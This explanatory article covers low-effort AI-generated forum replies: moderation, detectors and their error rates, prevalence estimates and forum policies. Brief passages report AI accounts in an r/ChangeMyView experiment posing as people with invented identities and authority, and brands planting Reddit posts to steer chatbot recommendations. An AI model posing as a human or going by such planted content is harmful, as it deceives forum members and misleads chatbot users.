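# Low-effort AI-generated replies in online forums and the rules against them

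## What is a low-effort AI-generated reply?

A low-effort AI-generated reply is a forum reply that was worded by a language model, took the poster little work, and gives readers nothing they couldn't have had without it. A language model (LLM) is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that writes text in answer to a prompt. Sarah Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, dates the problem to 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. These replies now appear on programming sites, advice forums and hobby boards. Many forums have rules against them, and moderators, most of them unpaid volunteers, decide which posts break those rules.

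The following example is invented. A member of a Linux forum starts a discussion under the title "Backup script fails only on Sundays". Every night at 2 a.m. cron, the Linux program that starts scheduled jobs, runs a script that copies the member's documents into one of seven folders. The folders have the names 1 to 7, one for each day of the week. From Monday to Saturday all goes well. On Sundays the script stops with an error: there is no folder called 0. The member quotes the error, adds that the disk is half empty, and copies out the part of the script that picks the folder, `date +%w`. A few minutes later this reply appears:

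> Great question! Backup scripts that fail on specific days can be frustrating. Here are some things to check:
>
> - Scheduling: Make sure your cron job runs on Sundays.
> - Permissions: Verify that the script has the correct permissions.
> - Disk space: Ensure there is enough free space on the backup drive.
> - Logs: Review your logs for error messages.
> - Conflicts: Check whether other tasks run at the same time.
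>
> By working through these steps, you should be able to identify the issue. Hope this helps!

The opening restates the title and adds some sympathy. The scheduling advice is irrelevant because the job evidently started on Sunday if it produced an error that day. Permissions don't change with the day of the week, and the script has no trouble with them on the other six nights. The member has already ruled out disk space and quoted an error message, so the advice to look for one doesn't help. Only the bullet about conflicts relates to Sundays, because some Linux machines run weekly maintenance early that morning. A reply that named the maintenance job might have been worth reading, although the missing folder rules it out here. The last line is a pleasantry. The reply is so generic that it would need almost no changes to answer a question about printing on Tuesdays.

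A useful reply can explain the problem and its solution in two sentences. `%w` numbers the days from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday, so on Sundays the script looks for a folder named 0. Changing `%w` to `%u`, which numbers the days from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, fixes the problem. Someone who didn't know this could still have helped by asking where the 0 came from.

A current model would very probably have found the fault if the poster in the example had given it the whole post instead of only the title. Models that do get the whole question tend to say too much. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 363 Stack Overflow questions about the languages in which engineers describe computer chips. Each question went, with no further instructions, to one of four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1. Nineteen engineers then compared the models' answers with the human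 answers that the askers had accepted. They marked 65.7% of the models' answers as redundant, typically because they gave several overlapping solutions where one would do, compared with 4.4% of the human answers. They found unnecessary background or summary in 69.1% of the models' answers and 5.8% of the human ones. The models' answers did not fully cover the accepted answer in 49.0% of cases, though this is not quite an error rate, since an accepted answer need not be the only good one.

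Yet the engineers found the model's answer more readable in 58.3% of cases and the human's in 35.1%. They could see which answer came from the model, so prejudice may account for some of these gaps. Still, the study gave the model a question and took its answer, as a hurried poster would, so the results suggest that a typical low-effort AI reply in 2026 contains something correct that the reader has to search for.

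"Low-effort" and "AI-generated" are separate properties. AskHistorians, the Reddit community where Gilbert moderates, has long removed jokes, bare links and "just google it", which people can write without AI. A member who had a model draft an answer to the Sunday question, then tested the answer and posted only the two sentences that matter, would be posting an AI-generated reply that isn't low-effort.

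### Bots, pasted answers and edited comments

Arguments about AI on forums often run together three practices, which differ in how much a person contributes.

| Practice | Who picks the thread | Whose point it is | Who words it | Who posts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | a program | a model's | a model | a program |
| Pasted answer | a person | a model's | a model | a person |
| AI-edited comment | a person | a person's | a person, then a model | a person |

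A bot account is run by a program that posts without a person approving each message. A bot doesn't have to use a language model, and some bots are welcome. Hacker News is a programmers' discussion site owned by the investment firm Y Combinator. Its moderator dang says the site has never allowed bots except whoishiring, the account that posts its monthly jobs thread.

A person can paste a chatbot's text into a forum without any programming. *ChatGPT-filter* (EndsOfInvention, 2023) reported in March 2023 that at least one member of the advice site Ask MetaFilter was answering questions with ChatGPT's text. *Properly moderate AI generated spam posts*, a complaint on the developer forum of the game platform Roblox, describes members who put someone's question into a chatbot and paste the result back with little or no change. One reply to that complaint is itself an example, perhaps posted as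 a joke. It opens by congratulating the complainant on spotting "a real structural issue", restates the complaint in bullets, and continues for hundreds of words about an imaginary "Human Presence Verification Layer". The website *Stop Sloppypasta* calls such text "sloppypasta" and defines it as model output that the sender pastes "unread, unrefined, and unrequested".

An AI-edited comment starts from a person's own words, which a model then corrects or rewords. Hacker News' *Guidelines* list generated comments and AI-edited comments separately. The two can be hard to distinguish, because a model may change more than the writer wanted. A Hacker News member, carsoon, describes asking models to alter the formatting code of some blog articles and finding that they had tried to change the wording too. Machine translation is the most sympathetic case, because the ideas are entirely the writer's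 even though the model chooses every word. The *Discourse LLM Policy*, written by the forum moderators of NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, treats translation separately for roughly that reason.

Readers see only the finished comment, so they have to guess how it was produced. Computer etiquette's *community forum moderation* (2026) describes a moderator who removed a new member's post because it appeared to be AI-written. The member protested, and a crowd of new accounts soon arrived in support. The advice column calls them a swarm of bots, but they could equally have been one person with several accounts, or a few loyal friends.

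Some people paste an AI's answer openly, beginning with "I asked an AI, and it said". In late 2025, the user embedding-shape asked in *Ask HN* whether Hacker News should forbid such replies. Several members compared them to writing "I googled this" and pasting the first search result. Others wanted to keep the label because they thought a ban would lead people to post the same replies without it. That seems a fair worry, but the label only makes the reply honest and doesn't improve its content. In an invented example on *Stop Sloppypasta*, somebody asks why fewer people have been opening the team's emails since the subject lines changed. The answer, headed "ChatGPT says", has six sections and never mentions the change.

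Whether quoted output is acceptable depends more on what the person adds to it. NixOS gives an example of a post it does not allow, which begins "I asked Claude about your configuration file, and it said" and continues with twenty paragraphs of output. In an example it permits, a member describes their own configuration and error message, quotes a few baffling sentences from Claude, and asks whether anyone can help. LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI, allows quoted output when the output is itself the subject of discussion. The software engineer Alex Martsinovich, in *It's rude to show AI output to people*, would also accept a member's offer to share a chatbot log with anyone who wants it, because readers can then choose whether to see it.

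### How a forum works

A forum consists of threads, each made up of an opening post and its replies. On Hacker News and Reddit, members vote replies up or down, and the votes help decide which ones readers see first. An account's karma is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes, according to Hacker News' *FAQ*. On Hacker News, karma unlocks small privileges, such as downvoting comments. It also gives some people a reason to post as much as they can.

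AI-generated replies also have the advantage of speed. Gilbert explains that on Reddit, earlier comments collect more votes, and Reddit's software then promotes them further. A model can answer a history question in seconds, so its answer can reach the top of the thread before anyone finishes a careful one, which may take hours to write.

A flag is a member's report asking moderators to look at a post. On Hacker News, dang explains, flags also push a story down the page, and enough of them will close it to new comments and hide it from most readers. Members can reverse this by vouching for a hidden post. Y Combinator's *Two HN Announcements* introduced vouching for members with 30 karma, the same threshold as for flagging. It explained that people sometimes flag unfairly and that software filters make mistakes. Members there have not had to give a reason for flagging, but in 2026 dang said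 he expected to add a list of reasons, including suspected AI writing.

Moderators can remove posts and suspend accounts. On Reddit, each community, or subreddit, has its own moderators. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) describe how posts reported by members or caught by a pattern-matching tool called AutoModerator go into a queue, where a moderator approves or removes each one. They surveyed 110 moderators, who together moderate more than 400 subreddits. Most regularly left the queue to read the surrounding conversation or the member's history. This context often provides useful evidence about a suspected AI reply, since a bland eighty-word comment is more suspicious when the same member has posted forty others like it.

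Forums also mark or restrict new accounts. Hacker News shows their names in green. *Understanding Discourse Trust Levels* (Atwood, 2018) describes the limits set by Discourse, the forum software that NixOS uses. By default, a new member can start up to three threads, post up to ten replies and include up to two links in a post, but cannot flag anything. These limits lift once the member has opened five threads, read thirty posts and spent ten minutes reading. When an established member flags a newcomer's post as spam, the software hides it immediately, and flags from several established members silence the account. The reading requirement will deter careless spammers but does little to stop a person using a chatbot, and the guide's 2025 update warns forum owners about members who use low-quality replies to reach higher trust levels.

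### Detectors and their errors

A detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Its detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that it correctly identifies, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly identifies as AI-written.

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 comments, of which models wrote 50 and people wrote 950. A detector marks 40 of the 50 as AI-written, a detection rate of 80%. It also marks 19 of the 950, a false positive rate of 2%. People therefore wrote 19 of the 59 marked comments, or nearly one in three. That proportion rises as AI-written comments become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

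A detection rate also depends on which model wrote the text. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) reports the results of two detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, on 223,775 Reddit comments. Fast-DetectGPT could reliably detect comments from only one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, while Binoculars could also reliably detect those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are well behind the models posters can use in late 2026.

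The same two rates apply to people who judge by eye. Gilbert admits that her team has sometimes banned real people it mistook for bots, and each of those bans is a false positive.

### What was new after November 2022

Spam and empty comments are much older than ChatGPT, and dang had already made a statement about generated comments and bots in August 2020. But low-effort comments used to be easy to recognise because they had to suit any thread, such as "Great post, thanks for sharing!" A fluent reply that used the asker's own terms took somebody at least a few minutes to write. Writing took longer than reading, so a reader could assume that a person had spent some time on the text. Martsinovich calls this lost guarantee "proof-of-thought".

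In December 2022, Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers generated by ChatGPT. According to the site's notice, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, many of these answers were wrong, but they looked as if they might be good and were "very easy to produce". Members were posting thousands of them, and it often took a detailed read by someone who knew the subject to tell that an answer was bad. The volunteers who maintained the site's quality could not keep up.

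The reply to the Sunday question is a small example of the same shift. In 2021, its poster would have had to know enough about Linux to think of permissions and logs, then type out the five bullets. *Stop Sloppypasta* estimates that the job now takes about ten seconds, but the member with the broken script still has to read the whole reply.

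## Who posts these replies, and how common are they?

A reply that takes ten seconds to make is worth posting for a very small reward, such as a badge, a few votes or the feeling of having helped somebody. Posters seldom explain their motives, so most of the evidence comes from moderators and other members, who infer a purpose from the pattern of an account's posts. These inferences vary widely in quality.

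### Rank, karma and pay

On the Roblox developer forum, a member who asks for help can mark a reply as the solution. Members suspect "forum farmers" of using chatbots to collect these marks. The complainant in *Properly moderate AI generated spam posts* counts 81 AI posts from one account and about 50 posts, many AI-generated, from another. A later message describes a poster who never returns to a conversation and "leaves a single lump of text on as many threads as possible". This is decent evidence of indifference, since fixing a bug usually takes some back and forth, but weaker evidence of motive. The member who brought up forum farmers wrote only that the aim was "apparently" to earn status, and another member doubted that one of the suspects was a farmer.

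People who post AI replies for votes may well get them. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) used a detector to pick out probable AI comments on Reddit, then compared their scores with those of other comments from the same subreddit and month. In 76 of 102 comparisons, they found no consistent difference. The AI comments scored higher in 25 and lower in one, r/worldnews in June 2023. Ten of these 26 differences came from r/relationship_advice. The researchers did not match comments by topic or by the author's popularity, so something other than the model's prose may explain the higher scores.

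On the blogging site Medium, by contrast, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* that articles their detector marked as AI-written averaged 69 likes, compared with 128 for the rest. Still, the Reddit result removes one reason to doubt the farming theory, namely that members would vote the replies down.

Some cryptocurrency projects offer members financial rewards for taking part in the forum discussions that decide how the project is run. If the reward depends on the number of comments, an AI-generated paragraph of agreement earns as much as a careful objection. Members of these forums complain about low-effort AI spam, but its connection to the rewards is inferred from the incentive. Confirming it would require payment records or an admission from a poster.

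### Marketing and hidden links

Marketers' motives are better documented. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands that plant stealth advertising on Reddit so that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini will mention them. OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have deals to use content from Reddit's forums, and chatbots often cite the site. A planted recommendation may fool a few Reddit members, and it can also reach people who never open Reddit but ask a chatbot what to buy.

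The journalist Koebler (2026) reports in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that companies selling peptides were spamming the biohackers subreddit to influence what ChatGPT and Google told their users. Peptides are short chains of amino acids that some people take in the hope of improving their health.

Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes how a brand can buy an old account and some votes, then post as a satisfied customer. Novaknown estimates that 20 upvotes would lift a post into the vote range of those that chatbots quote, which would cost about 40 cents at one vendor's advertised price of two cents per upvote.

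The trade in old accounts may also explain some replies that advertise nothing. Forums restrict or mark new accounts, so an account with a long, dull history is worth more to a marketer than a new one. A seller could build up that history with harmless AI-generated comments. This is a guess, because Novaknown describes what buyers do but not how sellers build up the accounts. It's also unclear how much of the marketing is AI-generated, since marketers can write fake testimonials by hand and have a reason to take care if they want to sound like real customers.

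Some posters add the advertisement later. In *LLM as posts on this forum*, a discussion among users of Apple computers, a member who moderates another large forum reports that bulk-produced posts there often turn into "linkjacking". The poster publishes something harmless, waits, and then edits in links, either as plain spam or to raise a website's ranking in search results. Waiting makes sense because moderators look hardest at a newcomer's first posts, and Discourse limits how many links those can contain. This is better evidence of motive than the pattern on the Roblox forum, because the added links show what the post was for. The moderator gives no count, so it is unclear how many accounts do this.

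### Members who mean well

The same moderator distinguishes these spammers from good-faith participants who are "for some reason" running their contributions through a model. Moderators can tell little about those reasons. Probably some of these members want to help but have no answer of their own, and others lack confidence in their English.

Websites themselves have encouraged the habit. LinkedIn put a "Write with AI" button in the box where members compose posts and later renamed it "Enhance post", according to the marketing news site PPC Land. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports that LinkedIn had removed the assistant from the post button by mid-2026.

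Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector, found more AI writing on LinkedIn, where people post under their own names and job titles, than on sites where they post casually or anonymously. This fits a typical user who worries about how they sound to an employer better than one who has something to hide, although Pangram's data include only the posts, not people's reasons for using AI.

La Cava and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that people, rather than bots, post much of the AI text on Reddit. About 2% of active users wrote all the comments that their detector marked. For a typical user in this group, 10% to 40% of comments were marked. A bot account that took all its text from a model should have a much higher share. However, the researchers set their detector to mark only the clearest cases, so it would miss many of a bot's comments. Also, anyone who writes many long comments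 by hand will eventually have a few marked by mistake, which produces the same mixed record.

### Autonomous agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, such as finding threads and answering them, without a person approving each step. Automation of some sort is common. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Srinivasan of LinkedIn, the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated "slop" comment attempts every day. This is a count of attempts, and LinkedIn alone decides what qualifies as one.

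Cruder bots sometimes post comments that are easy to recognize as automated. Marginalia's *New accounts on HN 10x more likely to use EM-dashes* (2026) lists Hacker News comments that consist of a ten-digit number, two Cyrillic letters, or several lines of random characters. These look like the output of a broken program, though someone could have typed the random characters by accident.

In the best-documented case of covert AI accounts on a discussion forum, outside researchers ran an experiment in which the accounts debated members of r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The researchers stopped after an outcry over the ethics, and Reddit then let the moderators release the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed them in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that more than two-thirds either adopted a personal identity or appealed to the reader's,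 and nearly all made some claim to authority. These comments were posted for research and were not low-effort in the sense of the Sunday example.

That case also suggests that any answer to who posts should include the person running the agent. An agent lets one person post far more, but that person still has a reason for running the accounts, as the researchers did and as a marketer or karma collector would.

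### From a detector's count to an estimate

Moderators' anecdotes can't establish how much forum writing comes from models, so researchers usually estimate it by running a detector over a sample of posts and calculating the share it marks. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used this method on web pages for the Pew Research Center in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* Fortune (2026) reported in August that the detector found strong signs of AI writing in a tenth of the 10,000 pages they gathered in July 2026, up from about 2% five years earlier. ChatGPT did not exist then, so most of that 2% is probably human writing that the detector got wrong.

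The share a detector marks has two parts: AI-written texts that it catches and human texts that it marks by mistake. Call the true share of AI-written texts *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false positive rate *f*. The measured share *m* is then

*m* = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

**true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)**

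Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-generated comments and marks 5% of a forum's comments as AI-generated. If its false positive rate is 1%, the true share of AI-generated comments is (5 − 1) / (90 − 1), or about 4.5%. If its false positive rate is 4%, the true share is (5 − 4) / (90 − 4), or about 1.2%. Out of 10,000 comments, the detector marks 500 in both cases, but people wrote about 96 of those in the first case and about 395 in the second.

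So when AI text is rare, the estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate, which may be uncertain. The detection rate matters less. If the detector in the first case caught only 80% of AI comments, the estimate would rise from 4.5% to about 5.1%. When AI text is common, correcting for false positives hardly changes the estimate, because there are fewer human texts to mislabel and many more of the marked texts are AI-generated.

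*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) applies this kind of correction and also adjusts for the sample's make-up. It estimates that about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). For the years before commercial chatbots, the uncorrected detector gave a substantially higher share than the corrected model. The one-in-four figure is more than double Pew's for the previous month. Part of the gap may come from counting AI-edited text, and part from the choice of pages. Neither figure is an estimate for forums, where replies may be short and moderators may delete them quickly.

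The table below gives the most useful figures for discussion sites. They are the shares marked, before any correction.

| Text | Date | Sample | Method | Share marked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | July 2024 | 982,440 comments from January 2022 to July 2024 | OSM-Det | 2.45% | Sun and colleagues |
| Long Reddit comments | 2022–2024 | 9.0 million comments in 51 subreddits | Fast-DetectGPT | up to 8.5% in one subreddit in one month | La Cava and colleagues |
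| Reddit replies | April–July 2026 | Reddit replies among about 1 million items seen by browser users | Pangram 3.3 | 1.9% | PPC Land |
| Reddit opening posts | April–July 2026 | Reddit posts in the same collection | Pangram 3.3 | 11.6% | PPC Land |
| Quora answers | August 2023 | 245,131 answers from January 2022 to October 2024 | OSM-Det | 38.95% | Sun and colleagues |
| Quora answers | September–October 2024 | the same answers | OSM-Det | about 20% | Sun and colleagues |
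| LinkedIn posts over 250 words | April–July 2026 | LinkedIn posts in Pangram's collection | Pangram 3.3 | over 40% | PPC Land |
| Hacker News comments by new accounts | February 2026 | about 700 comments | a search for dashes, arrows and other symbols | 17.47% | Marginalia |

### Reddit

Correcting for detector errors considerably lowers Sun and colleagues' figure of 2.45% for July 2024. Their detector, OSM-Det, wrongly marked 1.70% of 53,321 human-written Reddit texts as AI-written. If it caught about 98% of AI-written texts, roughly what its test scores suggest, the true share was (2.45 − 1.70) / (98 − 1.70), or about 0.8%.

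In the months of 2022 before ChatGPT, the detector marked only about 1.3% of Reddit comments as AI-generated. That is below the 1.70% false positive rate used in the calculation, so the formula gives a negative share of AI text for those months. The most likely explanation is that 1.70% is slightly too high for these comments. Using 1.3% instead gives about 1.2% for July 2024. With either rate, a headline of "2.45% of Reddit comments are AI-generated" would have been at least double the actual share, unless the detector missed far more AI comments than it did in testing.

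La Cava and colleagues compared 51 of Reddit's most popular subreddits. They kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or word fragments), about a quarter of the total, and counted a comment as AI-generated only when the detector gave it a probability of at least 99%. By this strict test, AI text was rare overall but reached 6.3% in r/askscience and 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice in July 2023. It never passed 1.3% in r/politics, and subreddits on sensitive subjects, such as r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth, had very little.

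The researchers suggest that people asking for facts attract quick AI answers, while people in political arguments want to express their own views. That seems plausible, but they observed only the comments, not why people posted them.

Their highest figure, 8.5% in r/teenagers in February 2023, may include some false positives. The detector had been flagging comments there as AI-generated since before ChatGPT's release, and many of them were repetitive and unpunctuated. La Cava and colleagues suspect these came from early text generators, but teenagers can also write this way.

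The estimate of the overall level is no more certain. Lowering the required probability from 99% to 95% doubled it, and Fast-DetectGPT has trouble recognising comments from many models. The length limit would also have excluded the Sunday reply, which has about 80 words. The study is therefore a more reliable guide to where long AI comments are most common than to how many low-effort replies Reddit receives.

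Researchers can work around an unreliable detector by comparing changes in its scores instead of the scores themselves. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* tests whether scores for sampled text rose more between 2021–2022 and 2024–2025 in communities that answer practical questions, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, than in hobby communities such as r/knitting. If a detector makes the same mistakes in both groups and both periods, those mistakes cancel out.

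The share of opening posts written by AI rose two to three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the others, but comments showed no such extra rise. As far as those detectors could tell, this counts against the idea that chatbot answers had flooded Reddit's advice communities in particular by late 2025. AI comments could still have risen equally in legal advice and knitting, since the comparison only measures differences between communities.

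The newest data also show a large gap between opening posts and replies. Pangram's browser extension checks text as people scroll, and the company analysed about a million items of at least 50 words from users who agreed to share their results. PPC Land reports that 98.1% of the Reddit replies were human-written, while 11.6% of the opening posts were AI-written. Longer texts were more likely to be AI-generated, but after Pangram allowed for length, an opening post was still 5.25 times as likely as a reply to be AI-generated.

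Replies made up 72% of the Reddit items but only about three in ten of the AI-written ones. Pangram thinks Reddit's action against high-volume spam replies may be the reason. Marketing could be another, since a planted recommendation needs a prominent place.

Pangram puts its false positive rate at 0.01%, low enough that the correction would change almost nothing. But a higher rate would matter a great deal for the replies. If the detector caught 90% of AI text and wrongly marked 1% of human replies as AI, the 1.9% figure would fall to about 1.0%.

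The sample is also unusual. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the results are probably a "lower bound", because people who install an AI detector are likely to avoid or block AI posters. But the results could instead be too high, because people who install AI detectors may read more about technology and software, the subjects in which Sun and colleagues found the most AI writing on Medium.

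Together, these studies suggest that models write perhaps one or two in every hundred Reddit replies long enough to test. The share is much higher in some communities and among opening posts. These figures cover only text that stayed up, because the help-seeking study dropped deleted and removed comments, and Pangram's users saw only what moderators and spam filters had left. A moderator reviewing reported comments would see a higher share. The detectors also do not measure effort, so they count both a thoughtful translation and a pasted list of generic tips as AI text.

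### Where "5% of Reddit and 40% of LinkedIn" comes from

Gilbert writes that as much as 40% of LinkedIn may be AI-generated, but only around 5% of Reddit. She puts the internet as a whole at around 16%, with a link to GPTZero, another company that sells a detector. Her figures for the two sites also match GPTZero's page, which lists LinkedIn at 39.5% and Reddit at 4.8% in a copy from June 2026.

GPTZero's page advertises a browser extension and includes a countdown to an entirely AI-generated internet. Its total, 14.4% of "the internet", comes from 428,890 texts marked as AI-generated out of 2,978,668 scanned. GPTZero doesn't say there how it chose the texts, how often the detector errs, or how many of the texts were posts rather than comments.

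The figures also change quickly. beSpacific's *The internet is filling up with AI* records a later reading in which the total was 16.0%, the figure Gilbert uses, and Medium's figure had risen from 22.3% to 34.3%. A change in which articles GPTZero scanned seems a more likely explanation for Medium's rise than writers changing their habits that fast.

Pangram's combined figure for Reddit is 4.4%, so two competing companies roughly agree. This is only mildly reassuring, because both promote extensions that scan whatever their users happen to read, and similar samples could produce similar errors. More importantly, 5% is a poor estimate for replies. In Pangram's breakdown, the rate for replies is less than half that, and opening posts raise the average.

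GPTZero's and Pangram's figures for LinkedIn agree partly by coincidence. GPTZero's 39.5% covers all the LinkedIn text it scanned, but Pangram's figure of just over 40% covers only posts of more than 250 words. For shorter posts, Pangram's figure was 30%, according to Fortune's July report. PPC Land reports that a third detector company, Originality.ai, classed 53.7% of long LinkedIn posts as "likely AI" in January 2026, but its 3,368 posts came from only 99 influential profiles. All three companies stand to gain from reporting high figures. Even so, no plausible false positive rate would bring LinkedIn's share down to Reddit's. LinkedIn posts were only 1.35 times as likely as comments to be AI-generated, and when Pangram compared texts of the same length, comments were slightly more likely to be.

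### Quora and Hacker News

On the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI share of answers peaked at 38.95% in August 2023, according to month-by-month results from Sun and colleagues. That figure circulates most easily, but it is the least typical. In their summary, they write that the share rose from 2.06% to 38.95% between January 2022 and October 2024. During 2024 it mostly stayed between 22% and 31%, and by September and October it had dropped to about 20%. Correcting for false positives lowers the share by less than a percentage point, because AI answers were so common.

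Sun and colleagues connect the rise with Poe, a chatbot service that Quora launched in 2023, and suggest that members later lost interest because it didn't meet their needs. They did not test this. The later drop could also mean that moderators removed more AI answers or that newer models became harder to detect. A fifth of Quora's answers is still far more than one or two in a hundred Reddit replies, and pasted answers do the most harm when they reply to questions, as these do. The Quora answers are now two years old, and there is no comparable newer figure for the site.

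There is even less evidence about Hacker News. In *How much of HN is AI?*, lcamtuf ran Pangram's AI detector on the site's top stories from February 2026 and checked the flagged ones by eye. Those stories are mostly articles on other websites, so the results can't show who writes the Hacker News comments about them.

Marginalia compared about 700 comments from newly registered accounts with about 700 recent comments from the site generally. Em dashes, arrows and similar symbols appeared in 17.47% of the new accounts' comments and 1.83% of the others, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. New accounts also mentioned AI more often, in 18.67% of comments compared with 11.8%.

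The symbols can serve as a very crude detector of AI text. If human members use them in 1.83% of comments, new human members use them no more often, and every AI comment contains one, then models wrote about 16% of the new accounts' comments. If only half of AI comments contain one, the share is about 32%. The assumption about new members is shaky, since they may write on different devices or spend longer polishing a first comment. The calculation also covers only new accounts, which may write a small part of what members read. It supports the suspicion that some new accounts post AI text, but it cannot give a percentage for Hacker News as a whole.

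Complaints are not a reliable measure of how common AI replies are. Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, examined 25 million comments from Hacker News and Reddit and found that accusers increasingly used insulting labels, above all "AI slop". They also compared comments that had drawn an accusation with similar comments that had not. The features that statistically separate AI text from human text did not predict which human-written comments people would accuse. A forum where members complain twice as often about AI may therefore have twice as many AI replies, or the same number and members who are quicker to complain.

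## Why do forums object to them?

People who call a reply "AI slop" may object to it for quite different reasons. The four most common objections are that the reply required more effort from its readers than from its poster, drew attention away from better answers, didn't express anyone's beliefs, or repeated what any reader could have got from a chatbot.

### What moderators worried about in 2023

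The most detailed early evidence comes from *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2025), for which Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They recruited only from communities that restricted AI content, and mainly from large ones, because large communities were more likely to have rules about AI. Of the largest 1% of subreddits, 20% had such rules, compared with 4% overall. The interviews can therefore explain why some moderators restrict AI, but not how many want to.

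Nine of the fifteen moderators said that AI content fell below their community's standards. They described answers that missed the question, hedged, or repeated themselves. Four moderators from communities that value accuracy worried about invented facts. An AskHistorians moderator called the text "truthy-seeming" because fake citations made it look well researched.

Ten moderators worried about AI's effect on relations between members, and many of them thought even a correct AI-generated answer could defeat the community's purpose. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive wanted people to explain things in their own words, since anyone who only wanted the information could already use Google or Wikipedia. Members of r/WritingPrompts write stories for practice, which they don't get if ChatGPT writes the story. A moderator of r/changemyview asked how members could change a poster's view "when you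 haven't actually stated your view at all".

Eight moderators thought AI made their communities harder to govern because it helped people produce more spam, trolling and disguised advertising. An r/news moderator described accounts that built up karma with automated comments before trying to sway a narrative. r/AskHistorians had to ask Reddit's staff to stop an attack by bots that used ChatGPT.

The moderators' level of concern varied. Both from r/explainlikeimfive were very concerned, while both from r/changemyview were only slightly concerned. Three thought AI could help people who write poorly in English, and an AskHistorians moderator was happy for a German-speaking expert to translate an answer with ChatGPT. Still, Lloyd and colleagues judged that all fifteen moderators saw more harm than good in AI content at the time.

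According to *The Double-edged Effect of Banning AI-generated Content* (2026), eighteen Stack Exchange communities banned AI answers within four months of ChatGPT's release, citing unreliable answers, plagiarism and a loss of social authenticity.

### Effort

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes that a comment should never take much less effort to write than its readers will spend reading it. Gwern describes a comment as a gift in both directions, because readers give it their attention assuming that the author tried to make it worthwhile.

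An AI-generated reply can take much less time to make than to read. Suppose somebody makes a 300-word reply in ten seconds. At 240 words a minute, each reader spends 75 seconds on it, more than seven times as long as the poster did. If the poster had instead spent fifteen minutes writing a reply of that length by hand, it would have taken twelve times as long to write as to read. This comparison is fairer than adding up all the readers' time, because 200 readers would together spend just over four hours on either reply, and nobody would complain about spending it on the handwritten one.

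The time it takes to write a reply matters to readers because someone who has to spend fifteen minutes on one will usually bother only if they think they know something useful. They no longer have that reason to hold back when AI can generate a reply in ten seconds.

But effort is a poor measure of a reply's value. An expert could type the fix for the Sunday backup script in under a minute. If the ten-second AI reply happens to be right and saves an hour for each reader with the same problem, five such readers are enough to make up for the time all 200 spent reading it. The objection to low effort is therefore strongest when a reply is unlikely to help, which readers can't know until they have read it.

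Gwern doesn't want to ban AI and asks only that a person improve the text before posting it, for instance by checking its references and correcting its mistakes. Most people may not do much of this, even when asked. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions, then gave them a model's version to edit until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed the model's text only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. They may have been satisfied with it, since they preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. However, a technical answer usually has to be tried out, whereas a person can check an opinion by reading it.

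### Crowding out

Gilbert argues that AI text takes "space and attention" from experts. Because Reddit favours early comments, her team at AskHistorians removes any that aren't in-depth answers, to leave room for a historian who may need an evening to write one. The team also removes Holocaust denial, because a lie takes less time to write than a careful correction and readers would see it before the correction appeared.

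The moderator is describing what she has seen, without measurements. Part of her account fits La Cava and colleagues' finding that probable AI comments on Reddit usually scored about as well as others, so voters probably won't push an early AI answer down the page. No one seems to have directly tested her last claim, that a popular AI answer keeps experts from posting their own. A researcher could test it by posting AI answers early on a random half of similar questions and counting the expert answers that follow on each half.

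Low-effort replies could also discourage people from contributing. A moderator of r/Eldenring, a video-game community, told Lloyd and colleagues that low-effort content puts off members who want to post something original. An expert who sees twelve replies may assume that somebody has already answered the question.

The objection that AI-generated replies crowd out others applies equally to any fast reply, including a quick joke, on sites that rank replies by votes. It matters much less on a forum that shows replies in the order they arrive and gets three or four per thread.

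### Experiments with AI in discussions

The best counter-evidence comes from a November 2026 experiment reported in *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026), in which 221 students discussed Thanksgiving on a forum-like site over four days. Three threads contained only people, three had generic AI agents, and three had agents with invented personal profiles. After every two human comments, one agent got a chance to reply.

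In the human-only threads, 63% of participants got no reply. This fell to 27% in threads with generic AI agents and 21% in threads with AI agents that had profiles. The students also wrote about a wider range of things, as the average similarity between their own posts fell from 0.40 to about 0.30.

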